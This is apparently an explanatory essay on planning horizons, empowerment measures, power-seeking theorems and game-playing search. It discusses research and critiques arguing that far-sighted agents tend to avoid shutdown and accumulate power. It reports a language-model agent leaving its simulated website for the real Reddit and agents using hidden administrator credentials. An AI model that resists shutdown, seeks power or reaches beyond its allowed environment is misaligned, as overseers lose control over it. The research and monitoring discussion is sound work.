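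These were the models of 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than running a shop, where there are many possible actions and often several good plans. But a shop manager has more chances to correct mistakes, and success on long tasks depends on catching errors as well as avoiding them. A system with 99% reliability that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors gets as far as one with 99.9%.

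### Planning with a flawed model

A system can also carry out its plan perfectly and still fail because its forecasts were wrong. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that in this case a system can get better results if the horizon it uses to choose actions (the planning horizon) is shorter than the one used to judge the results (the evaluation horizon). If the system has a perfect model of its environment, the only reason to shorten the planning horizon is to save computation. A shorter planning horizon also protects against overfitting when the model is estimated from data, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns.

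Suppose the system has tried each action only twice. About a quarter of the actions that work half the time will have worked both times, so they will look as if they always work. A planner that looks far ahead can build long plans out of such actions, and the plan it rates highest may be the one that depends most on actions that succeeded by luck.

Jiang and colleagues proved that a longer planning horizon can increase the number of policies that might be optimal. They fixed the rewards and counted every policy that would be optimal under some set of rules for how actions change the situation. When the discount factor γ is 0, the only such policy is to take the highest immediate reward, as long as no two actions tie for it. The number never falls as γ rises. If some situations offer a higher maximum reward than others and each situation allows two actions, the count eventually reaches at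 least a quarter of all policies, which is 256 of 1,024 when there are ten situations. Having more candidates makes it easier for a bad policy to look like the best one.

They also proved an upper limit on the loss from planning with γ when the evaluation uses a larger discount factor, γₑ:

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

The loss is the shortfall from the best policy in the situation, or state, where that shortfall is largest. R is the highest possible reward per step, S the number of states, A the number of actions, N the number of policies that could be optimal, and n the number of times the system has tried each action in each state. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

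The first part is the loss from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows quickly with γ. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies 1/(1 − γ)² by 100. Since errors shrink only with the square root of n, keeping the second part constant takes at least 10,000 times as much data. The total is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate horizon.

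This limit is too loose to help a designer choose a horizon. With ten states, two actions, γ = γₑ = 0.99 and a 5% risk of failure, it guarantees nothing until the system has tried each action more than 100,000 times in each state. But the pattern also appeared in simulations with far less data. The researchers generated 1,000 random environments, built a model of each from 2, 5, 10 or 20 tries per action in each state, and evaluated the resulting policies at γₑ = 0.99. Longer planning horizons always looked better in the estimated models, but in the environments themselves, performance improved with γ up to a point and then got worse. With more data, the best γ moved closer to 0.99.

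### When nobody can forecast the future

More data doesn't always help, because some events are unpredictable in practice. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that this limits what even a superhuman planner could gain. In their weather example, a sophisticated model forecasts the next few days far better than a simple rule does. Further ahead, small uncertainties grow until the best model does no better than the seasonal average. They expect business and politics to be similar, since both depend on many people who are hard to predict.

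If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI system's advantage over people should be largest at short and medium horizons. They expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have a large advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification as short-term, because others can judge the result on its own merits. A strategy to maximize a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can be confident that it works until the company has tried it.

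Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If processing information were the key to leading a large company, they argue, its leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence because companies choose leaders for several traits at once, which lowers their average on any single trait, even if more of it always helps. The data also cover only the human range, and a much more capable system might find strategies that no person would.

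A more fundamental objection to the comparison with the weather is that wealth and technology can keep growing, at least for as long as most plans last. A weather system stays within fixed bounds, so the effects of where it started eventually fade, whereas an early advantage in wealth or technology can persist and may even grow. Suppose two companies start out equal, and one grows by 5% a year and the other by 7%. After 10 years the second is 21% larger, and after 50 years it is more than two and a half times as large. Its managers could achieve this by reinvesting slightly better each year, without forecasting any particular event 50 years ahead.

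Unpredictability limits how far ahead a system can plan in detail more than it limits the value of a long horizon. Unlike a system with a short horizon, one with a long horizon has a reason to accumulate money, knowledge and allies, and it can use excellent short-term skills to get them. A defender of the essay could answer that growth is the predictable part of the future, and that simple rules such as "save and reinvest" already capture most of it. This seems right about elaborate plans with many branches, which depend on detailed forecasts, but it doesn't show that long horizons are useless.

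### Learning from distant rewards

Barak and Edelman also argue that long horizons are hard to train for. If a system gets a reward only at the end, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10% risk per step, only about 1 in 200 runs gets through 50 steps. Training chess programs was still feasible because each position has few legal moves and a program can return to any position and try something else, which is rarely possible in the outside world.

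Developers now train language models to reason and act by rewarding success, as Sinha and colleagues note. A single reward at the end of a long run doesn't show which of the many decisions mattered, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a review of how such training assigns credit to actions. The resulting noise depends on the method and the task as well as the length of the run. In one case, agents rewarded only at the end of each run settled into safe, repetitive behavior.

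In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that long horizons make learning harder in principle, with the number of attempts needed to learn a good policy growing in proportion to the horizon. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) disproved this with a method in which the number of attempts grows only with powers of the horizon's logarithm. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies the paper's bound on attempts by about eight, whereas proportional growth would multiply it by a thousand.

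The method starts with a long list of candidate policies, chosen so that for any environment of the given size, at least one is nearly optimal. It then uses observations from one policy to simulate the others, so it doesn't have to try each one. This works because a longer attempt also provides more observations, and the environment's rules stay the same at every step.

The result depends on several assumptions:

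- The environment has a limited number of states and actions, and the system can recognize which state it is in.
- The rules don't change from one step to the next.
- Rewards are never negative, and the total for each attempt is at most 1, however long it lasts.
- The cost of learning is the number of complete attempts, so an attempt of a million steps counts the same as an attempt of ten.

Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the dependence on the horizon completely, but the number of attempts in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, avoid this exponential growth. They limit regret, which is the reward a system misses while learning, compared with following the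 best policy from the start. Over K attempts with S states and A actions, their limit is roughly √(SAK) + S⁸A³, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term dominates as K grows, and it is the same as for problems in which every attempt lasts a single step.

In this sense a long horizon makes learning no harder, but the second part of the limit is very large. With ten states and two actions, S⁸A³ is 800 million. A system can lose at most 1 per attempt, so the limit rules nothing out until the system has made about that many attempts. The result also depends on the rules staying the same at every step. If they can differ, a longer task involves more to learn, and Zhou and colleagues note that regret then generally has to grow with about the square root of the horizon. A shop has far more than ten states, and its suppliers and customers change over time.

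Experiments with neural networks show how hard long horizons can be in practice. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots on recordings of up to a billion steps of behavior, about 1,000 times more than is usual for such research. The tasks included moving eight cubes into place and steering a humanoid body through a giant maze. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Enlarging the networks to as many as 591 million parameters didn't solve the problem.

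This is partly because many such methods estimate the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one, which depends on the one after that, so errors pass backward and accumulate. Park and colleagues showed this with a simulated combination lock. At each position, one of two buttons moves the system forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared a method that updates each estimate from the next step with one that updates it from 64 steps ahead. On a lock with 4,096 positions, the 64-step method shortens the chain of estimates from about 4,096 links to 64. As the locks got longer, the one-step method got worse much sooner. Its individual updates were about as accurate as the other method's, but its final estimates were much further off.

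Shortening the chain in this way also helped with the robots, as did using one network to choose an intermediate goal and another to pursue it. Only a method that combined both ideas made real progress on all four tasks, although it didn't master them all. The robots got closer to their final goals, which were as distant as before, because each part of the system had to learn over a shorter distance.

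But a designer can shorten the horizon too much. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that cutting recorded behavior into short pieces can destroy information that no learning method can recover. In the choice between options A and B, for example, suppose a system's records cover only the ten steps after each choice. In those records, A yields 10 and B yields nothing. The system will choose A, however many such records it has and however well it learns from them.

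## Breadth, and how it multiplies with horizon

Looking far ahead is only useful to a system whose actions can change what happens later. How much they can change depends on the breadth of its action space, and the number of actions is a poor measure of breadth. A system with a hundred buttons that all ring the same bell can only choose whether to ring it.

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposes a better measure than the number of available actions. One of its examples is the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. More moves are better, other things being equal, but the count is misleading when several actions have the same result or when one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat actions with the same effect as one, and measure in bits how much difference an agent's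 choices can make. They call this quantity empowerment.

### Counting outcomes instead of actions

Imagine an observer who sees only how things stand after a system has acted and tries to work out what the system did. The more the observer can tell, the more the actions affected the result. Information theory expresses this as a difference, in bits:

information = uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty that remains once the actions are known

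This information depends on how often the system takes each action. If the system always takes the same action, the later state carries no information about its choice. Empowerment is the maximum information over all choices of how often to take each action. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to the later state. For n-step empowerment, the system chooses a sequence of n actions, and the later state is the one after the last action.

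In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so no uncertainty about the later state remains once the actions are known. The uncertainty before the actions are known is greatest when all reachable states are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore log₂ of the number of reachable states, as Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013). The hundred buttons lead to two states, bell or no bell, so they provide 1 bit.

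A switch that cuts the power to a whole city also provides 1 bit of empowerment, however many homes it affects, because they all go dark together. Ten switches for ten districts would provide 10 bits, because they allow 1,024 combinations. So empowerment measures breadth by the number of things a system can change separately. Like optimization power, it doesn't measure how much each outcome matters.

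The original definition of empowerment counts only differences the agent can perceive. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated agent in a grid with a box it can push. The agent's empowerment is higher near the box if it can sense where the box is, and the same everywhere if it can't. To judge what an AI system might do to the world, it makes more sense to count actual states, whether or not the system can perceive them.

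### From one step to ten

A walker who can step left or right can end up in one of 2 places after one step and one of 11 after ten. Now suppose the walker can also step up or down.

| Steps | Left and right only | All four directions | Gain from up and down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 places, 1 bit | 4 places, 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 11 places, 3.46 bits | 121 places, 6.92 bits | 3.46 bits |
| 100 | 101 places, 6.66 bits | 10,201 places, 13.32 bits | 6.66 bits |

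The same two extra actions add 1 bit over one step and 3.46 bits over ten. Let x be the walker's horizontal position and y its vertical position. A step right raises both x + y and x − y by 1, and a step left lowers both by 1. A step up raises x + y and lowers x − y, and a step down does the opposite. Each step therefore combines two independent choices, whether to raise or lower x + y and whether to raise or lower x − y. After ten steps each number has 11 possible values, so the walker can be in any of 11 × 11 = 121 places.

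More generally, a system that can move k separate things up or down by one notch at every step has k × log₂(n + 1) bits of empowerment after n steps. Breadth contributes the factor k, and the horizon contributes log₂(n + 1). Because these factors multiply, being able to move one more thing adds more empowerment over a longer horizon, and extra steps add more when the system can move many things.

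The walker's empowerment grows slowly with the number of steps because many paths lead to the same place. A step left cancels a step right, so the 1,048,576 ten-step paths in four directions end in only 121 places. When every sequence of actions leads to a different state, as in typing, a choice of A actions at each of H steps leads to A to the power H states, and empowerment is H × log₂ A bits. Ten letters from an alphabet of 26 provide 47 bits. Adding capital letters doubles the number of actions, which adds 1 bit per letter typed, or 10 bits over ten letters and 1,000 bits over a thousand.

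This is the upper limit in any environment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the same limit for a broader version of the measure, which counts whole sequences of events and lets the agent react along the way. For the walker with four directions, the limit over ten steps is 20 bits. Running a shop probably falls between walking and typing, because a manager can reverse a price change but can't unsend a message.

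Empowerment also stops growing once a system can reach everything. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 squares, in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Over a single step, an agent in a tiny room has as much empowerment as one in an open field, as long as it isn't next to a wall. Over five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on the square, so the agent can reach between 11 and 46 squares. Over 100 steps, it can get from any square to any other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere and more steps don't increase it. Adding a box that the agent can push would increase the number of reachable states, but only if the agent has enough steps to get to the box.

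### The costs of search and noise

Every extra available action makes planning harder. With four actions to choose from at each step, there are about a million possible ten-step plans, and with eight there are about a billion. Doubling the number of actions multiplies the number of H-step plans by 2 to the power H.

When every plan leads to a different outcome, empowerment in bits is exactly log₂ of the number of plans. Empowerment then grows in proportion to the horizon, while the number of plans to search grows exponentially. For example, someone guessing a particular ten-letter string as a whole faces about 141 trillion possibilities.

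Systems can often avoid such a search. In the walker's grid, a system needs to remember only one path to each place. Extending these paths step by step takes only 1,540 moves over ten steps, instead of checking a million complete plans. Salge and colleagues describe a similar shortcut by Anthony and others, which keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extends them. But keeping one path per state doesn't help when every path leads to a different state, which is also when breadth and horizon provide the most control. The system then needs some sign of progress along the way. If somebody confirmed each correct letter of the ten-letter string, 260 guesses would always be enough.

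Noise is another limit, because it weakens the link between actions and results. The mouse on ice has two options, left and right, but slips the other way a quarter of the time. If it picks each direction half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about where it ends up. Knowing which direction it picked still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the mouse has only 0.19 bits of empowerment.

The loss grows with each noisy step an effect passes through. Suppose a shop manager sends a yes-or-no instruction through a chain of people, each of whom reverses it 25% of the time. The manager has 0.19 bits of influence on what the first person passes on, 0.05 on what the second does, and less than 0.001 on what the fifth does. A long horizon helps little here unless the manager can check what arrived and correct it. Most work on empowerment assumes that an agent fixes all its actions in advance,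 but Salge and colleagues cite an example by Capdepuy in which reacting to results along the way increases empowerment.

### Control that a system has but doesn't use

Empowerment measures how much control is available to a system, regardless of how skillfully the system uses it. An expert and a beginner facing the same chess position have the same empowerment over the next move. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about lottery tickets. Some action would get you the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win.

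They illustrate this with a system that makes two choices in a row, each from an enormous number of actions. Half the first actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the second actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one second action leads to a third state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. So the actions lead to only five final states, or 2.3 bits.

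A system that explores by trial and error will soon find three of the five states, but it will almost certainly never find the two rare actions on the right. If each final state has a random value between 0 and 1, a system that acts blindly averages 0.5, one that can reach the best of the three easy states averages 0.75, and one that knows about all five averages 0.83. For the system that has found only three, the left side offers more choice, although the right side has more states.

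Control can be useless for what a person wants, even when they use it well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine an assistant that decides which of a person's controls work. The person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it.

- If the assistant enables a board of seven switches and blocks the controls that lead to the goals, the person can flip any one switch or none at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 courses of events, or 9 bits, but none of the goals is attainable.
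- If it enables the goal controls instead, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them. That makes 13 courses of events, or 3.7 bits, and every goal is attainable.

An assistant designed to maximize the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches. So a high empowerment score helps a system achieve its goals only if those goals depend on the things it can change.

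Empowerment also differs from optimization power. A walker who reaches the far right in ten steps achieves 10 bits of optimization measured against random steps, but has only 3.46 bits of empowerment, because empowerment gives all 11 reachable places equal weight. If the walker can also go up and down, random steps lead to the far right even more rarely, so reaching the same place scores 20 bits even though the walker has gone no further. Comparing systems with different action spaces therefore requires the same baseline for all of them.

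### Estimating empowerment in language-model agents

Counting reachable states is impractical for an agent that reads web pages and writes text, partly because many different texts can describe the same situation. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method that estimates "effective empowerment" from records of what an agent saw and did. Effective empowerment is the information that the agent's own choices carry into later states. It depends on the agent's skill as well as on the environment, because it is based on the choices the agent makes rather than the best possible mix of actions.

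Suppose an agent on a login page ends up in the administrator's account one time in eight overall, but half the time after typing a certain word. Typing that word makes the outcome four times as likely, which gives a value of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Effective empowerment is the average of these values over the agent's situations, actions and later states. Each later state is a random number of steps ahead, and the discount factor γ sets how far ahead it usually is.

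The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent on many tasks and record what it observed, what it did and what it observed later.
2. Use a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers.
3. Train a network to pick the real later observation out of a set that also includes observations from other runs. It does this both with and without information about the agent's action.
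4. Compare the scores. If knowing the action makes the real outcome easier to pick out, the action probably influenced it.

The calculation uses no goals or rewards, although the agents had goals while the researchers recorded them.

Song and colleagues tested the method on two games in which they could calculate the true values, a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving disks between three rods, with 81 possible arrangements. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means identical order. When the researchers described the same situations in varied language, simple counting was off by about 0.30 bits in the grid, compared with 0.05 for the new method.

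In these games, agents with higher effective empowerment earned more reward. Removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid with movable boxes and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules and available moves stayed the same, so the drop came from the agents' reduced skill.

The results were mixed when four language models attempted more realistic tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of its four areas, the correlation between effective empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. The online shop showed no clear relationship, perhaps because many of its tasks required reasoning about prices as well as finding the right page. Across all four areas combined, the correlation was only 0.39, though measures of how much an agent's behavior varied had even weaker correlations with reward, from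 −0.04 to 0.16.

One experiment ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a customer-service test. On airline tasks, effective empowerment rose with model size from 0.59 to 0.74, matching the order of the models by reward. On retail tasks, the empowerment order was reversed. All three models failed at least 93% of the retail tasks, and the smaller ones invented tool calls whose varied error messages counted as influence. With only three models, neither result is strong evidence about agents in general.

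On tasks involving a simulated copy of the discussion site Reddit, a Qwen model performed badly but had a misleadingly high effective empowerment score. In 40% of its runs, it had left the simulation and gone to external websites, including the real Reddit. This was useless for the task, but it is interesting for safety because the agent's actions reached further than the researchers intended, which a measure of task success alone would not have shown.

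In another test, agents had to find an administrator's username and password on a hidden page before they could begin their tasks. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. Estimates can fall below zero even though true values can't. Typing a password changes little at first, but a correct one gives the agent a wider choice of actions at every later step. Since the method detects such steps without a list of forbidden actions, it might help people monitor agents.

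The paper acknowledges that having more options isn't always better, since one excellent job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. Its measure also misses indirect influence on what other people believe and do, which is a serious gap for assistants that work mostly by sending messages. Nobody knows the true values on the simulated websites, so the evidence that the estimates are accurate comes from the games.

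### Why most goals favor open options

Administrator access helps with many tasks, so agents with very different goals have the same reason to get it. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this idea. In their setting, a goal is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. They define the power of a state as the reward the agent can expect from there on if it acts optimally, averaged over many reward functions:

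power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best discounted total from this state − reward for this state)

Subtracting the current state's reward leaves only the rewards the agent can still affect, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can go straight to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. With n such states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

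Unlike empowerment, this measure doesn't require choosing a fixed number of steps, because γ sets how much later rewards count. It also reflects control over what happens along the way. If an agent can choose both where it goes first and where it ends up, it may be able to collect a high reward at each stage. Empowerment as originally defined depends only on the final state.

A simple example shows how horizon and breadth combine. An agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor. From the corridor it can go to any of n rooms and stay there. The rewards for being off, for the corridor and for each room are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

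With γ = 0, only the next state matters, so the agent compares being off with being in the corridor, and each is equally likely to be better. With γ close to 1, the corridor hardly matters, because the agent passes through it only once. The agent instead compares being off forever with staying in the best room forever. The off state and each of the n rooms are equally likely to have the highest reward, so entering the corridor is better with probability n/(n + 1).

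| | One room | 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| **γ = 0** | 50% of goals favor staying on | 50% |
| **γ close to 1** | 50% | 99% |

The agent tends to stay on only when it has both a long horizon and many rooms. A long horizon with one room creates no such tendency, and neither do 99 rooms with the shortest horizon.

The proof by Turner and colleagues doesn't require random rewards. If a far-sighted agent does best to switch off under some assignment of rewards, then swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms makes it best to enter the corridor instead. So every assignment that favors switching off has a partner that favors staying on, which means that at least half of all assignments with a clear preference favor staying on. If there are several rooms, some assignments that favor staying on have no such partner.

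The theorem generalizes this argument. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then the action with more options is optimal for at least as many assignments of the rewards. One version holds for every γ, but it requires the two sets of options to match closely, including in when the agent visits each state. Another covers agents that maximize only long-run average reward, for which γ is effectively 1. In this version, only where the agent can end up matters, so the theorem applies to many more environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while survival leaves thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

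The result assumes that the agent acts optimally, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent always knows which one it is in. Irregular randomness in the environment can break the match between sets of options. "Most" means that every way of assigning the rewards counts equally, although designers don't pick goals at random.

An action that leads to more power also isn't always the best choice. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3 because it is a detour for most goals. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

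### From most goals to actual systems

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that such theorems don't support fears of an AI catastrophe. He points out that although power may help with many goals, an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

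This objection seems right about what the theorem establishes. Avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking control of the world. An agent whose goal is to save whales also has more power, in the theorem's sense, if it is in a better position to save them. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

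Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts states. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can never leave. Suppose the corridor leads to 3 rooms and Dreamland has 997 states. By the earlier calculation, 99.7% of goals would then favor Dreamland. If we believe this, we can easily avoid the danger by offering every AI system a Dreamland. If we don't, because an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, we can't predict what agents will do from the number of states alone.

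Optimization power has the same weakness when it counts every outcome equally. A defender of the theorem could count only the differences that goals are likely to depend on. Very few goals depend on which sheep an agent is counting, while many depend on whether it has money or electricity. This answer is sensible, but it requires assumptions about goals, which the counting argument was supposed to avoid.

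Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a system by rearranging its rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to these two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, three quarters of the possible rearrangements rank a crime highest, but he is no more likely to commit one. If training reliably gives AI systems decent values, the number of bad alternatives doesn't matter much.

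The main question is still how reliable training is. One way to make the argument more realistic is to consider only goals that fit an agent's behavior in training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends the importance of power-seeking, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argued formally that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad, because it no longer treats every rearrangement as equally relevant, but it still requires assumptions about which of the remaining goals an agent learns. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost. It also notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimize reward, which is a reason for caution in applying the theorems to them.

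Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. Thorstad offers this as evidence that language models understand more than the literal wording of a goal. The refusal shows that the model can recognize an unacceptable plan, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent will do over a long task, as the return of the shop assistant's discount codes suggests.

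Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. He agrees that the existing theorems make narrow assumptions about goals and environments, but points out that both critics mainly show that the idea that power is useful for most goals lacks support, not that it is false. He defends a version of it for agents that maximize the average value of the final outcome, whatever values they assign to outcomes. But he proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its goals.

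Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent choose freely between two of them. Option B gives it a 50% chance of choosing freely among all ten, and otherwise a random outcome. If the agent cares only about getting one particular outcome, B succeeds 55% of the time. A succeeds only if that outcome is one of its two, so B is better for eight of the ten possible goals. If the agent cares only about avoiding one particular outcome, A always succeeds and B succeeds 95% of the time, so A is better for all ten goals. We can't say which option most agents would take without knowing which kind of goal they have.

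An option that let the agent choose freely among all ten outcomes would be at least as good as any other, whatever the agent's goal. Tarsney therefore thinks we can predict more from the usefulness of power when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. To have that chance, an agent would need actions that affect almost everything that matters to it and enough time to use them. Neither Leela nor the shop assistant was close to having such a chance.

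## Game-playing programs: deep planning inside fixed rules

Leela has no power outside chess, but it plays chess far better than any person. Its design follows AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and played at random. In nine hours, using thousands of specialized chips, it played 44 million games against itself. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

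### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero's neural network, like Leela's, gives each legal move a probability as a first guess and forecasts the game's result. The forecast, v, ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If draws are impossible, v = 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning.

A tree search then improves on these first guesses. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation has three steps:

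1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest score, then the opponent's highest-scoring reply, and so on, until the line reaches a position that the search hasn't explored yet.
2. Use the network to evaluate this new position.
3. Go back along the line and update the average value of every move on it.

*OptionZero* (2025), a paper on a later program of this type, gives the formula for the score:

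score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through this move, and P is the network's probability for it. n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and N is the total for all moves from this position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) gives a fuller version, which replaces c with a term that grows slowly with N.) The first part of the formula favors moves that have led to good positions, and the second favors moves that the network rates as promising but the search has rarely tried.

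Suppose there are three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations.

| Move | P | n | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.00 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has a higher average and a higher probability. If that simulation reaches a position worth 0.85, B's average rises from 0.05 to 0.25 and its score rises to 0.50, so the search tries B again. If B keeps leading to good positions, it will get most of the simulations. In a match, AlphaZero and Leela both play the move with the most simulations.

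The search results also train the network. Suppose that after 800 simulations A has 200 visits, B has 560 and C has 40. The search then recommends the three moves with weights of 25%, 70% and 5%, while the network's first guesses were 60%, 30% and 10%. Training moves the network's probabilities toward the search's weights, and its forecast v toward the final result of the game, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It does this by reducing

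loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of (search weight × ln P) + a penalty for large network weights

In the example, the middle part is 1.09, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's weights. If the network had forecast 0.1 and AlphaZero had then won, the first part would be 0.81. A better network makes the next search more accurate, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

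This loop gives AlphaZero a horizon that covers the whole game, even though its search usually stops long before the end. The final result of each game trains the forecast for every position in it, so the forecast can account for moves the search doesn't reach.

### What search and training each contribute

Good training reduces the amount of search a program needs to play well. In its chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, but it used its trained network to focus on the most promising moves.

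Search strengthens the Go program KataGo, which learns in much the same way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) estimates that without search, KataGo's network plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that a later version is superhuman with only 64 search simulations per move.

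*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far additional training can replace search during play. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, small enough for another program to play perfectly, so he could compare his networks with perfect play. On the 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position. For example, a player that needed 300 simulations per move would need about 20 after ten times as much training.

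Jones had thought that search needed much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He explains that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. Whether extra compute is better used for training or search probably depends on how many games the program will play, because it is trained once but searches at every move.

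Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of their games. The odds are the same in a simpler contest, where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. This amounts to picking the best of n answers, where each doubling of n adds about one bit of optimization. Jones suggests that Hex players may in effect draw from a pool of strategies that grows with their computation, but he says the match could be a coincidence. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that playing strength also rises predictably with computation in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

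Each extra row and column multiplied the training computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so the 9×9 board needed about 118,000 times as much as the 3×3 board.

Search helps less when a program's predictions are poor. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that has to learn how its actions change the game. More search helped it a lot in Go, but in Atari games the gains were small and stopped at around 100 simulations, perhaps because its learned model was less accurate there.

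For years, specialized programs have been stronger than the best people at chess, shogi and Go, but their skill doesn't carry over from one game to another. AlphaZero's method works for all three, yet a network trained for chess can't play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

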